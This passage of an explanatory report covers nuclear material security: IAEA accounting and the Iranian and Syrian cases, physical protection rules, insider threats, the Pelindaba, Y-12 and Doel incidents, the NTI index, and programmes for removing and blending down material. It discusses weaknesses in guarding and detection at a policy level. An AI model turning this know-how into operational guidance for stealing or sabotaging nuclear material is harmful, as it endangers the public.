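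The 2,400 kilograms missing from the American plutonium accounts raise the same difficulty on a national scale. The gap equals 300 significant quantities. If the government had known its total plutonium supply to within a standard error of 1 percent, the gap would be about two standard errors, enough to raise an alarm in the example above. Poor estimates of past production and waste remain the most likely cause, and Stanev and Fetter add that some of the plutonium may still be inside processing facilities. These explanations do not rule out a theft, because 8 stolen kilograms would be only about 0.3 percent of the gap.

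### Looking for what nobody declared

A perfect balance shows only that the declared material is still there. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, an agreement that states can choose to accept. It gives inspectors more information and lets them visit more places, including some with no nuclear material, such as workshops that make centrifuge parts.

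Inspectors can also wipe surfaces and check the dust for tiny particles of uranium. Such traces can show that material was once in a place the government never declared, but not how much there was or where it went. Traces at several undeclared sites in Iran led to an investigation that has lasted years. Western officials suspect that the traces come from a secret weapons programme that ended in 2003, according to the Associated Press story *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (Liechtenstein, 2026). Iran denies seeking nuclear weapons.

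The protocol's weakness is that a government can refuse it. Iran signed it in December 2003 but never brought it into force. It applied the terms voluntarily at times and stopped in February 2021. Since then inspectors have had no access to Iran's centrifuge workshops, and the IAEA has concluded that it cannot give credible assurance that the country has no undeclared material.

In the same month Iran also stopped following the current rule on when a state must describe a new nuclear facility. The rule requires a description as soon as the state decides to build, whereas the original version required one about 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The IAEA considers the current rule binding on Iran, the only country with a comprehensive agreement and significant nuclear activities that does not apply it.

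### Iran's enriched uranium

On June 13, 2025, Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States joined in on June 22. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors. It estimates that when the bombing began, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of this, and the agency estimated the rest from Iran's own information and the past operating records of its plants. If all 440.9 kilograms were enriched to 60 percent, they contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities.

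In June 2026 the IAEA reported that it could provide no information on the "current size, composition or whereabouts" of Iran's enriched uranium. Before the war, Iran had stored some of its highly enriched uranium in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. Commercial satellite images later showed regular traffic around the entrance, but they cannot show what the vehicles were carrying.

By the end of July 2025, the agency was telling Iran that its monthly check of the HEU was overdue. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspections, but in November Iran declared the agreement terminated. By late February 2026, inspectors had returned at least once to every undamaged facility that held nuclear material, but to none of the bombed ones. Then the United States and Israel attacked again, and the inspections stopped. Iran has since allowed inspectors only into the Bushehr nuclear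 power plant.

Iran's government argues that the attacks and the threat of more have made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". It has an obvious reason not to disclose where the material is while two countries are bombing its nuclear sites. The IAEA replies that Iran cannot suspend the agreement under any circumstances, but it has offered to take the security concerns into account, for example by reviewing one plant's design at an office in Tehran instead of at the site. The attacks explain why inspectors might not be able to enter a damaged tunnel during a war, but they are a less convincing reason for refusing, for well over a year, to report on the stock at all.

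That plant is an enrichment facility at Isfahan, which Iran declared on June 12, 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that morning. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still did not know in November 2026 exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in the Isfahan tunnels. Under the rule that Iran stopped applying, the agency would have learned of the plant when Iran decided to build it.

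The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance on June 12, 2025, mainly over the investigation of undeclared sites. The agency's statute requires the board to report such a finding to the UN Security Council. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, says the board repeatedly delayed the report to give Iran more time. The board voted to report Iran on September 9, 2026, by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. Liechtenstein notes that new penalties are unlikely because Russia and China, which both voted against the resolution, can veto them.

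On November 19, at the board's next meeting, the same four governments again pressed Iran to let inspectors into the bombed sites and accused it of "stonewalling". The Reuters story *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Iran had still not said what had happened to its HEU.

If inspectors return, they will have to close a material balance that has been open since June 2025. Their opening stock is 440.9 kilograms of uranium, and the closing stock will be whatever Iran can show them. A shortfall of 42 kilograms would be one significant quantity. It might be hard to tell whether the bombing had buried or scattered the missing uranium or somebody had moved it.

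None of this is evidence of theft, and most of the concern is about what Iran's government might do with the material. But the gap also affects the risk of theft, because the IAEA cannot tell whether Iran knows where every container is or whether its staff lost track of some in the attacks.

### Syria's hidden uranium

Inspectors in Iran lost track of material that they had once measured, but in Syria they had never seen the material at all. Israel bombed a building in the eastern province of Deir al-Zor in 2007, and the IAEA began investigating the following year. In 2011 it concluded that the building had very likely been an undeclared nuclear reactor and found Syria in non-compliance, as The National (2026) recounts. Bashar al-Assad's government denied it, and the inquiry made little progress for years.

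In 2024 inspectors took samples at three places in Syria and found a significant number of particles of processed natural uranium at one of them. Shetty (2025) reports that some of the particles were consistent with turning ore concentrate into uranium oxide, an early step in making fuel. Assad fell from power late that year, and the new government gave the IAEA unrestricted access.

On July 17, 2026, Syria wrote to the IAEA to declare a further site. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, visited it with inspectors in August and at first spoke of "a few tons of nuclear material", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Watchdog finds ‘tons’ of nuclear material in Syria*. By early September the inspectors had confirmed about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, or about seven significant quantities. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that 55 tonnes of it were in fuel rods. The inspectors had to tear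 down walls and squeeze through narrow passages to reach the uranium, according to ABC News' *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (2026).

Natural uranium is not weapons-usable, and a thief could do very little with it. It mattered because the reactor could have turned some of it into plutonium. Grossi said the design was "very efficient" at producing material for weapons, though he would not judge what the Assad government had intended. The IAEA also confirmed that the building Israel had bombed was a reactor under construction.

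The agency had therefore been right about the reactor since 2011, but it did not find the fuel until a new government told it where to look. No material balance could have revealed the uranium, because Syria had never declared it. The bombing and the particles gave inspectors grounds for suspicion, but they needed the government's cooperation to reach the material.

The IAEA now considers its questions about Syria resolved. The UK government (2026) agreed that the board could take Syria off its regular agenda, but said it was still waiting to hear where the material had come from. The uranium remains in Syrian custody, and inspectors have installed cameras at the site. Grossi said the agency did not mind whether Syria kept the uranium or sent it abroad, as long as the agency always knew where the material was "until the last gram". Tracking every gram is more realistic for fuel rods, which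 inspectors can count and seal, than for plutonium in solution at a plant.

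## Guarding material against theft

An inventory can reveal a theft only after it has happened. Physical protection is meant to prevent theft, and each government arranges it at its own sites, guided by a treaty and more detailed advice from the IAEA.

### What the treaty requires

The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material opened for signature in March 1980 and took effect in February 1987, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material (CPPNM)*. Its members must protect civilian nuclear material while it travels between countries, and may not export or import any without assurances that it will be protected on the way. They must also make stealing nuclear material a crime, prosecute or extradite suspects, and help one another recover stolen material. The criminal-law duties covered civilian material inside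 a country from the start, but the duty to protect material ended when the shipment arrived.

In July 2005, members adopted an amendment that closed this gap. The amended text, published by the UK government, covers peaceful nuclear material "in use, storage and transport" and the facilities that handle it. According to the European Commission (2006), each member must now set up a system of physical protection, pass laws for it, name an authority to carry them out, and apply 12 "fundamental principles". These include stronger protection for more dangerous material, several layers of defence, a current assessment of the threat, and a security culture, in which staff at every level take security seriously. Members must also share information on sabotage and credible threats of it, according to World Nuclear News' *Amendment to key security agreement enters into force*.

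The amendment needed ratification by two-thirds of the members and took effect only in May 2016, almost 11 years after its adoption. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* lists 138 parties. According to the *2026 NTI Nuclear Security Index* (2026), 47 countries have still not ratified it. The index comes from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit that Sam Nunn, of the Nunn-Lugar programme, helped to found. Most countries have no weapons-usable material to guard, but their laws still matter because thieves could hide or move material there.

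The treaty constrains even its members loosely. They promise to apply its principles only as far as is "reasonable and practicable", and it leaves responsibility for protection entirely with each state. It provides for no inspections and excludes material in military use, which is most of the world's weapons-usable material. Members can press one another at review conferences, and the next is due in 2027.

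### Sorting material by category

The IAEA gives more specific advice in INFCIRC/225. The advice is not binding in itself, but a supplier can make it binding. US rules, as reproduced by FindLaw, require countries receiving US nuclear exports to protect them at least as well as the 2011 version recommends. That version is still current, but a revision is coming.

INFCIRC/225 sorts material into three categories according to how useful it would be for a bomb. The Convention uses nearly the same table for material in transport. The main thresholds for fresh material are:

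| Category | Plutonium | Uranium-235 in HEU | Where the guidance would keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2 kg or more | 5 kg or more | An inner area, inside a protected area |
| II | 500 g to 2 kg | 1 to 5 kg | A protected area |
| III | 15 to 500 g | 15 g to 1 kg | An area with limited access |

The strictest protection applies to Category I material, which starts at 5 kilograms of uranium-235 or 2 kilograms of plutonium. These are a fifth and a quarter of the IAEA's significant quantities, roughly the amounts needed for a bomb, which leaves some margin in case thieves strike more than once. For Category I, the guidance recommends a locked and alarmed strongroom, constant surveillance whenever anyone is inside it, searches of people and vehicles, and an alarm station staffed day and night.

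Governments may place some spent fuel one security category lower than the same material when fresh, because radiation from spent fuel makes it dangerous to carry. The rule relies on thieves wanting to survive, which was a safer assumption before the suicide attacks of 2001.

Categories help a government spend its money where a theft would do the most harm, but how many guards a store needs and how thick its walls should be depend on who might attack it.

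### Choosing an attacker to plan for

A design basis threat is the official description of the attackers and insiders that a site must be able to defeat. It covers their numbers, training, weapons and vehicles, and whether an employee helps them. Governments keep the details secret, but the United States publishes an outline that includes attackers with military training, help from inside, vehicle bombs and cyberattacks.

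Such a description gives "adequate" security a fixed meaning, because the operator can design defences and the regulator can test them against the same imaginary enemy. But if the description assumes a weak enemy, a site can pass every test and still lose to a strong one. Assuming a very strong enemy would require each operator to maintain something like a small army. Governments usually limit what the operator has to defeat and take responsibility for anything worse, which works only if the police or armed forces can get there in time. Because the details are secret, outsiders can't check whether a government has set the limit sensibly or chosen one that its operators could already meet.

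### Why the alarm has to come early

Fences and vaults can only delay a well-equipped group, so they must hold long enough for guards to arrive. Security engineers therefore compare how long the remaining barriers will hold after the alarm with how long the guards need to respond.

Suppose intruders need nine minutes to get through all of a site's barriers. An alarm sounds as they start on the outermost one, and enough guards can be in position six minutes later, with three minutes to spare. If the outer sensor fails and the first alarm sounds halfway through the nine minutes, four and a half minutes of delay remain. The same guards then arrive a minute and a half too late, even though the barriers are as strong as before.

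In this example the alarm must sound within the first three minutes. A barrier that intruders pass before it sounds gives the guards no extra time to respond. Moving the sensors outward may therefore help more than strengthening a wall, and a strong outer fence without sensors is a poor investment.

The six minutes also have to include the time it takes to find out whether the alarm is real, since animals, bad weather and faulty equipment can set off sensors. Someone watching a working camera might decide that in a few seconds. If the camera is broken and an officer has to spend four minutes going to look before the guards set out, the total becomes ten minutes and the guards arrive too late to stop the intruders.

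Guards must arrive in time and then win the fight. If the alarm comes early enough for them to arrive in time in 90 percent of attacks, and they stop the attackers in 80 percent of those cases, the guards defeat 72 percent of all attacks. More or better-armed guards could raise the 80 percent but wouldn't help against attacks that nobody detected.

Guards have a second chance to stop thieves, who must get out with the material after reaching it, whereas saboteurs may complete their attack as soon as they reach their target.

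These figures are guesses until somebody tests them. The most realistic test is a force-on-force exercise, in which a mock attacking team tries to reach a target while the site's guards try to stop it. Many sites also depend on outside help, so it matters whether their guards and the local police have ever practised together. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *5 Data Points You Should Know from the 2026 NTI Index* (2026) reports that 33 of the 50 countries and areas with nuclear facilities or weapons-usable material hold joint exercises, but only 21 hold them every year. No country has added a requirement for such exercises since 2023.

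### Insiders

An employee with a key and a reason to be in the room meets no delay and sets off no alarm, so the nine minutes in the example drop to zero. Insiders can also choose when to act, notice which cameras are broken, and take so little at a time that each theft is smaller than the errors in the site's accounts. Or they can give outsiders the information needed for a theft and never touch the material themselves.

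Insiders have played a role in nearly all documented cases of nuclear theft or sabotage, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. This is a strong reason to worry about staff, but it does not mean guards and fences are useless. The record leaves out outsiders who see a well-guarded site and give up, so the insider share may be high partly because the barriers deter outsiders.

The usual defences against insiders begin with vetting. Before giving someone access, the operator or the government checks for crimes, debts, drug use and links to violent groups. Someone who was trustworthy when hired may later run up debts, change beliefs, or face threats to their family, so a single check at the start of a career soon goes out of date.

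A two-person rule requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone handles the material, each able to see what the other is doing. If one employee in 200 were willing to steal, only one randomly chosen pair in 40,000 would both be willing. But conspirators would try to get paired together, and colleagues who have worked together for years may stop watching each other. Operators can make collusion harder by rotating the pairs and dividing up duties, so that the person who keeps the records never has the key to the store. Searches and radiation detectors at the exits may also catch someone carrying material out.

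Coworkers are often the first to notice that someone is behaving strangely, but only 26 of the 50 countries and areas require nuclear staff to report suspicious behaviour. A legal duty gives a worried employee an impersonal reason to speak up, though it doesn't guarantee that anyone will report a friend or that a manager will act on the report.

Progress on these measures has long been poor. In its 2023 assessment, the Nuclear Threat Initiative gave countries with nuclear facilities a median score of 34 out of 100 for preventing insider threats, the lowest it had recorded. It attributed the fall to weaker vetting in France and Ukraine, though Finland, Japan and three other countries had improved. An international working group now shares methods among governments, and *Advancing INFCIRC/908 Insider Threat Mitigation International Working Group* (Noonan and Landers, 2026) sets out its programme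 for 2025 to 2027.

### Pelindaba, 2007

Pelindaba, near Pretoria, is South Africa's main nuclear research site. It stored hundreds of kilograms of HEU, much of it from the weapons the apartheid government had built and then dismantled. On the night of November 8, 2007, two armed groups attacked the site. As Bunn recounts, four men got through an electrified fence without setting off an alarm, entered the emergency control centre and shot a worker in the chest. They spent about 45 minutes inside the perimeter without meeting the site's security forces, and left the way they had come. The guards exchanged fire with the other group, which also escaped.

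An IAEA team that visited at South Africa's invitation in January 2008 found no evidence that the intruders had threatened the sensitive nuclear areas. That is reassuring about the uranium, which had further protection of its own, but less so about the perimeter. Nobody has publicly established what the men wanted. The delay and guard response times discussed in the example above hardly mattered here, because a person the intruders had attacked raised the first alarm. Bunn thinks the intruders may have had inside knowledge of the security system. Testing only whether each sensor works would not show how the site copes with attackers who know how to get past the sensors.

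### Y-12, 2012

The Y-12 complex at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, holds the main American store of HEU for weapons. Before dawn on July 28, 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through several fences and reached the outside wall of the storage building. They hung banners, painted slogans and splashed blood on the wall. They did not get inside, and probably could not have with the tools they had.

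The fence sensors detected the intruders. But the Energy Department's inspector general, who investigated that summer, found that the guards had become used to frequent false alarms and that a camera that should have shown them the area had been broken for about six months. Guards inside the building heard hammering and assumed it was maintenance work. The first officer to reach the activists did not promptly detain them. The inspector general described "troubling displays of ineptitude" and also blamed federal officials for relying too much on the contractors' assurances that security was sound.

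The site's security tests had also been misleading. In 2004 the inspector general reported that some Y-12 guards had seen the attack scenarios before a 2003 exercise, which made the results unreliable. A few months after the break-in, the inspector general also found that a written security test had circulated among the guard contractor's staff before inspectors could give it. Y-12 was among the most expensively protected sites in the world. Most of its defects would have been cheap to repair, but staff had come to tolerate them, which is a failure of security culture.

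### Doel, 2014

In August 2014, someone at the Doel nuclear power plant in Belgium drained the lubricating oil from a steam turbine. The turbine overheated and the reactor shut down. The Nuclear Threat Initiative put the damage at about €30 million. Investigators concluded after seven years that the saboteur was an insider, but never had enough evidence to bring charges. The turbine was outside the nuclear part of the plant, and the sabotage released no radiation.

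The failure to identify the saboteur shows that the plant could not tell who had been at a given piece of equipment at a given time. The operator later added cameras and required people to work in pairs in some areas. NTI takes the failure as a sign that staff lacked a good enough system for reporting suspicions, which is plausible but less clear from the case.

The investigation also drew attention to a contractor's technician who had passed a security check and worked at Doel before leaving in 2012 to fight with jihadists in Syria. Investigators have not linked him to the sabotage, which happened after he left. His case illustrates how poorly a clean record predicts what someone will do a few years later. No material was missing after the sabotage, but a thief with the same access would have had the same advantages.

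### How the index measures security

Three well-known failures can't show how well the average site is guarded. The most systematic attempt at a wider picture is the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) index, produced with the research company Economist Enterprise. *About the NTI Nuclear Security Index and Radioactive Source Security Assessment* explains the method. The 2026 edition covers 175 countries and Taiwan in three rankings. One ranks the 22 countries with at least a kilogram of weapons-usable material on how well they secure it against theft. Another ranks the remaining 154 on their support for global efforts, and the third ranks 48 countries and areas with nuclear facilities on protection against sabotage.

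Researchers score each country from 0 to 100 on weighted questions. For the 22 countries that hold material, the questions fall into five groups: the amount of material and number of sites, security and control measures, support for international norms, domestic laws and institutions, and the risk environment, which includes corruption and armed conflict. When NTI changes the questions, it rescores earlier editions to keep the results comparable. A panel of specialists advises on the method.

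The index's main limitation is that it relies on public information. Researchers can read a law that requires background checks, but they can't see how carefully anyone carries them out. They also can't test the guards or read a secret design basis threat. The score could therefore be too low for a government that guards its material well but publishes little, and too high for one with excellent rules but inattentive guards. The Nuclear Threat Initiative gives governments a chance to correct the data, but only 26 of the 49 it consulted in 2023 took part.

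The total score also reflects factors other than physical protection. A country can lose points because its stockpile grows or fighting breaks out near a plant, even if its guarding hasn't changed. These factors affect the risk of theft, but the scores for security measures are a better measure of physical protection than the total.

The headline counts in NTI's main comparison cover 50 countries and areas, but only 22 of them have a kilogram or more of weapons-usable material. The 26 that require staff to report suspicious behaviour could therefore include all of those 22 or none of them.

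The figure for cybersecurity is more informative. Only 12 of the 50 require annual cybersecurity assessments at their sites, so at least ten of the 22 holders of weapons-usable material have no such requirement. Computers run the cameras, alarms, door locks and material accounts at many sites, and a thief could benefit if an attacker interfered with them to delay an alarm. NTI considers annual assessments "the bare minimum" now that attackers use AI. The figure covers only rules, and some operators presumably test their systems without being required to.

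### The fall in the American score

The United States' score fell more in 2026 than any country's ever had between two editions, and Russia's also fell sharply. Both countries have suspended international cooperation on nuclear security, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative attributes the US decline mostly to the loss of independence at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the civilian regulator.

The method scores a regulator's independence under domestic institutions, not under security measures. The record fall therefore mainly reflects a judgement about the regulator that supervises the guards and does not show that the guards have become worse. It also has little direct bearing on the largest American stocks, which belong to the Energy Department and have their own security system.

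Supervision of civilian sites appears to be weakening. In the spring of 2026 the commission voted to phase out the force-on-force inspections it had led since 1991 (Bangor Daily News, 2026). The inspections tested every operating power reactor once every three years. The companies will lead the drills themselves from 2028, according to *Nuclear Energy Regulators Roll Back Security Drill Requirements* (Frazin, 2026). In June the commission proposed a wider revision of its security rules, after an executive order from President Trump called for a "wholesale revision" of its regulations. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the industry, argues in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the aim is simply to save reactor owners money.

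The commission's chair, Ho Nieh, defended the planned security cuts in March, six months before the index came out. Camacho (2026) reported in *US nuclear regulator defends end of post-9/11 security posture* that Nieh played down the risk to American plants from the war with Iran. The companies can also reasonably claim to know their own plants, and they already run drills between the official ones.

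The break-in at Y-12 suggests that drills alone are not a reliable test of security at power reactors. Y-12's contractors had vouched for its security and its guards had seen test material in advance, but a broken camera came to light only after three trespassers got in. The comparison is imperfect, because Y-12 stores weapons material and a power reactor is mainly a target for sabotage. The commercial plants where a thief could find highly enriched uranium are the Category I fuel facilities. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* also covers these facilities, but it combines their inspection results with those of the reactors, so the public cannot judge how well any one facility would protect its material against theft.

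## Reducing the amount of material to guard

Bunn traces a site's theft risk to the quantity and quality of its material, the strength of its security, and the capabilities of the likely thieves. Better guarding improves only the security, which can lapse, so guards, cameras and drills have to keep working for as long as the site holds weapons-usable material. Removing the material ends the risk of theft from that site, regardless of how strong its security is or how capable the thieves are.

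Removal is most attractive where the owner has little need for the material. Proper protection can cost millions of dollars a year, which is hard to justify for a little-used research reactor. Removal is also attractive where a government may lose control of its territory. Ukraine promised in 2010 to give up its HEU, enough for four bombs, and the last of it left in 2012, according to the White House (2016). Russia first invaded two years later. Better guarding is the only option for material that a government insists on keeping, such as warheads and submarine fuel.

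Moving material to another site does not always eliminate the risk. The material can be stolen in transit, and once it arrives, it adds to the stock that site must guard, unless someone makes it unusable.

### How much there is

At the start of 2025 the world had about 1,810 tonnes of weapons-usable material, according to *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts.

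| Material | In weapons or available for them | Not available for weapons | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEU | 1,100 tonnes | 140 tonnes | 1,240 tonnes |
| Separated plutonium | 140 tonnes | 430 tonnes | 570 tonnes |

These columns only roughly match military and civil use. The 140 tonnes of HEU include fuel reserved for naval reactors. The 430 tonnes of plutonium include about 90 tonnes that the American and Russian governments had set aside from weapons use, mostly from their weapons programmes. The other 340 tonnes or so are civil and belong mostly to Britain, France, Russia and Japan. Many of the military figures are estimates by outsiders, with large uncertainties.

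Russia and the United States hold 79 percent of the world's weapons-usable material, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The global stock of highly enriched uranium (HEU) is slowly shrinking. The American stock fell from 740.7 tonnes in 1996 to 585.6 tonnes in 2013, according to a fact sheet from the Nuclear Security Summit (2016). Stocks of civil plutonium, however, have been growing in several countries.

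The amount of material is a poor guide to the risk of theft, because a thief needs only a few kilograms and will look for the least secure site. In 2009 Bunn counted about 130 research reactors that still used HEU fuel, many with minimal security. Their fuel was a tiny share of the world total, but he ranked them alongside facilities in Russia and Pakistan as the places where theft was most likely. Many held too little for a bomb, but a group could steal from more than one.

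### Converting, returning, blending and consolidating

Conversion removes a reactor's need for HEU. Engineers redesign the fuel to use low-enriched uranium, which is less than 20 percent uranium-235. This is difficult because the reactor still needs at least as much uranium-235 as before. Supplying a kilogram of uranium-235 takes 1.1 kilograms of uranium at 90 percent enrichment, but about 5 kilograms at just under 20 percent. The extra uranium has to fit into the same space, so the new fuel must be much denser. If a reactor has few users, closing it may be simpler than converting it.

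Conversion leaves the old HEU behind, and the country that supplied it often takes it back. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) returned 45 kilograms to the United States from a reactor at Kyoto University. It also brought back nearly 700 kilograms from Britain, the most it had ever moved to the United States, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

Blending down makes HEU unusable for a bomb by mixing it with uranium that contains little uranium-235. One kilogram at 90 percent, mixed with about 20 kilograms of natural uranium, becomes 21 kilograms of ordinary power-reactor fuel at 5 percent. Reversing this takes an enrichment plant, which terrorists do not have. Blending is also a fallback when the supplier will not take material back. Argentina blended down about 4 kilograms that could not be returned to the United States because of their form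 and composition, according to a White House fact sheet on Argentina. It had also converted its medical isotope production to low-enriched uranium, so it did not need to replace the HEU.

Plutonium has no equivalent remedy. Government studies have repeatedly concluded that a group able to make a bomb from weapons-grade plutonium could also make one from the plutonium in ordinary spent fuel, so mixing the two achieves little. Owners can use plutonium as reactor fuel, which destroys some of it and leaves the rest in intensely radioactive spent fuel. They can also mix it with a substance that is hard to separate out, then bury the mixture. According to the IPFM's blog, the Savannah River Site in South Carolina recently finished mixing about 20 kilograms of Swiss plutonium this way. The site has also received plutonium from Sweden, Belgium, Italy, Germany and Japan.

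Consolidation moves material to fewer sites. Suppose 20 sites each have a one in 1,000 chance of a theft every year. The chance of at least one theft is then about 2 percent a year. Moving everything to two equally secure sites cuts that chance to 0.2 percent, and the money saved can pay for better guards. The drawbacks are the risk during the moves and the larger amount a successful thief could take.

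### Project Sapphire and the Russian uranium deal

The first well-known removal was Project Sapphire in 1994. When the Soviet Union collapsed, Kazakhstan inherited about 600 kilograms of HEU at a fuel factory. This was enough for more than 20 bombs, and Kazakhstan had no use for it. An American team packed the material and flew it out, and the United States compensated Kazakhstan with money and aid. The uranium went to Y-12, the Tennessee complex that three peace activists broke into in 2012. The operation ended the risk of theft from a weakly protected factory, but the uranium still needed guards until it was blended down.

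In a far larger project, agreed in 1993, Russia blended down 500 tonnes of surplus HEU from its own weapons and sold the result to the United States as power-reactor fuel. The fuel supplied nearly a tenth of American electricity for 15 years, according to the White House (2014). The White House equates the 500 tonnes with 20,000 warheads. That is exactly 25 kilograms each, so the figure was probably calculated from the tonnage rather than by counting dismantled weapons.

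Early estimates put the price at about $12 billion, or $600,000 per warhead using the same conversion. Much of that money came from power companies that needed fuel anyway, a source of funding few other security measures have had. The deal permanently eliminated the 500 tonnes as bomb material, but it did not clear Russia's sites. In 2009 Bunn still described the country's stocks as spread over more buildings and bunkers than any other country's.

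### The Nuclear Security Summits

The four summits between 2010 and 2016 concentrated on smaller stocks in many countries. By the last one, governments had removed HEU and plutonium from more than 50 facilities in 30 countries, or confirmed that the material had been blended down. The total was more than 3.8 tonnes, according to remarks by President Obama published on govinfo. That is about 0.2 percent of today's world stock and less than a hundredth of the Russian deal. But it averages about 76 kilograms per facility, and many of them had enough for a bomb.

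A Nuclear Security Summit summary from before the last meeting lists 12 countries that had given up all their highly enriched uranium (HEU): Austria, Chile, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Libya, Mexico, Romania, Serbia, South Korea, Turkey, Ukraine and Vietnam. In 15 countries, 24 reactors and isotope plants had also converted from HEU or shut down.

Some of the claims went too far. In 2016 the White House declared all of South America free of these materials. Ten years later, an American team removed HEU from a disused research reactor in Venezuela, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NNSA removes HEU from legacy Venezuelan research reactor*. The team shipped the uranium in a spent-fuel cask, so the 2016 declaration may not have covered spent fuel, but the site still had HEU to guard.

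The U.S. office that converts reactors and removes material received $464 million in 2023 and $496 million in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development Appropriations for Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation*. The administration asked for $377 million for 2025. These sums also pay for disposal in the United States, so dividing them by the kilograms removed abroad would overstate the cost of removing each kilogram.

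### Reprocessing and new HEU

While some countries were giving up material, others were producing more. France, Russia, Japan, India and China all separate plutonium at civil reprocessing plants. Russia's declared civil stock grew by 1.2 tonnes in 2024, to 66.1 tonnes, according to the IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026). That increase equals 150 significant quantities. China last declared its stock for the end of 2016, when it had 40.9 kilograms.

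Supporters of reprocessing want to get more energy from the same uranium. Ted Garrish, head of the US Department of Energy's nuclear energy office, calls used fuel "an immense, untapped energy resource". Scott Roecker of the Nuclear Threat Initiative replies that France subsidises its programme, and that Japan has spent billions on one that has yet to start operating. *Trump plan to give start-ups plutonium harvested from Cold War–era nuclear weapons* (Kovac, 2026) quotes both. Japan owns 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium and Britain 116.8 tonnes, which suggests that they have not used it as fast as they separated it, and this weakens the energy argument.

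China plans to use its plutonium in breeder reactors, which can make more plutonium than they consume. Zhang (2026) reports in *China likely started operation of its second CFR-600 breeder reactor* that China probably began trial operation of a second large one this autumn. The first runs on Russian HEU, under a contract that covers seven years of fuel, and an industry source told Zhang that the second does too. Russia is supplying HEU to these reactors while other countries convert much smaller ones away from it. China may later switch to fuel it makes itself, and the terms of the Russian supply bar China from using the reactors' plutonium for weapons.

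Military production continues as well. Pakistan makes HEU and plutonium for weapons, and India makes plutonium for weapons and HEU for naval reactors, according to the IPFM's *Fissile material stocks*. The agreements meant to reduce American and Russian military plutonium have broken down. Russia suspended its part of the main agreement in 2016 and formally left it in October 2025.

### Fuel enriched to just under 20 percent

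Most power reactors use uranium enriched to about 5 percent. Many new designs need high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), enriched to between 5 and 20 percent, which lets a small reactor run longer between refuellings. The American company Centrus produced its first 900 kilograms of HALEU by 2025 and plans to make 12 tonnes a year, with the first new capacity due in 2029. Urenco, a European company, plans to make up to 27 tonnes a year in Britain from 2031.

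Demand is growing too. Centrus has agreed to supply fuel for up to five reactors that the start-up Oklo wants to build in Ohio, according to World Nuclear News' *Centrus, Oklo deal secures fuel for Ohio reactor deployment* (2026). The US government has also promised HALEU for an Air Force reactor and a NASA mission to Mars, according to World Nuclear News' *Radiant and NASA awarded US HALEU allocations* (2026). Part of the supply will come from removed material, as Savannah River is to process the Venezuelan uranium into HALEU, according to k4i's *U.S. Removes All Enriched Uranium from Venezuela's RV-1 Reactor*.

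HALEU is enriched to below 20 percent, the line that defines HEU, so the strictest security rules do not apply to it. Kemp, Garwin and three co-authors argued in *Science* in 2024 that this line is not a safe boundary when a reactor holds large amounts of fuel just below it. They wanted governments to reconsider the rules before the industry grew. Converted research reactors also use uranium just under the line, but in far smaller quantities. If Centrus enriched all 12 tonnes of its planned yearly output to just under 20 percent, it would produce about 32 significant quantities of low-enriched uranium. HALEU is still a much less attractive target than HEU or plutonium, so their argument supports tighter security more clearly than a ban.

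### Surplus plutonium for reactor companies

The United States had been diluting its surplus weapons plutonium and burying it in New Mexico. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to stop, except where it had legal obligations to South Carolina. That October the department offered industry 19.7 tonnes of the plutonium, about 2,460 significant quantities. It chose Exodys Energy, Flibe Energy, Oklo, SHINE Technologies and Standard Nuclear, and began negotiating with them on May 27, 2026.

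The Department of Energy (2026) argues that the plan turns a multibillion-dollar liability into fuel. The companies would pay for the processing plants and submit security plans, and the department promises continuous monitoring and "strict independent oversight". The companies say access to plutonium would speed up their reactor projects, according to S&P Global's *US DOE negotiating with reactor developers to use surplus plutonium for fuel* (2026). The plan could also improve security, because a reactor would destroy some of the plutonium and make the rest much harder to steal.

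That benefit comes only after the material has been transported, stored and processed. Those steps could take years because, as of May 2026, no operating American reactor was designed for plutonium fuel. Measurement errors can also most easily hide a theft during processing.

Daniel Speyer, a nuclear engineer at New York University, told Kovac he was not convinced that start-ups could store plutonium properly. *Trump Administration Providing Weapons Grade Plutonium to Sam Altman* (Wilkins, 2025) quotes Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, who would worry less if he "could trust the federal government to impose the right standards". The Department of Energy would authorise the plants it is promoting, which makes it important who provides the independent oversight. The plan may also make it harder to persuade other countries to give up plutonium. For now the security objection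 is stronger than the case for the plan, because burying the plutonium did not depend on reactors that nobody has built.

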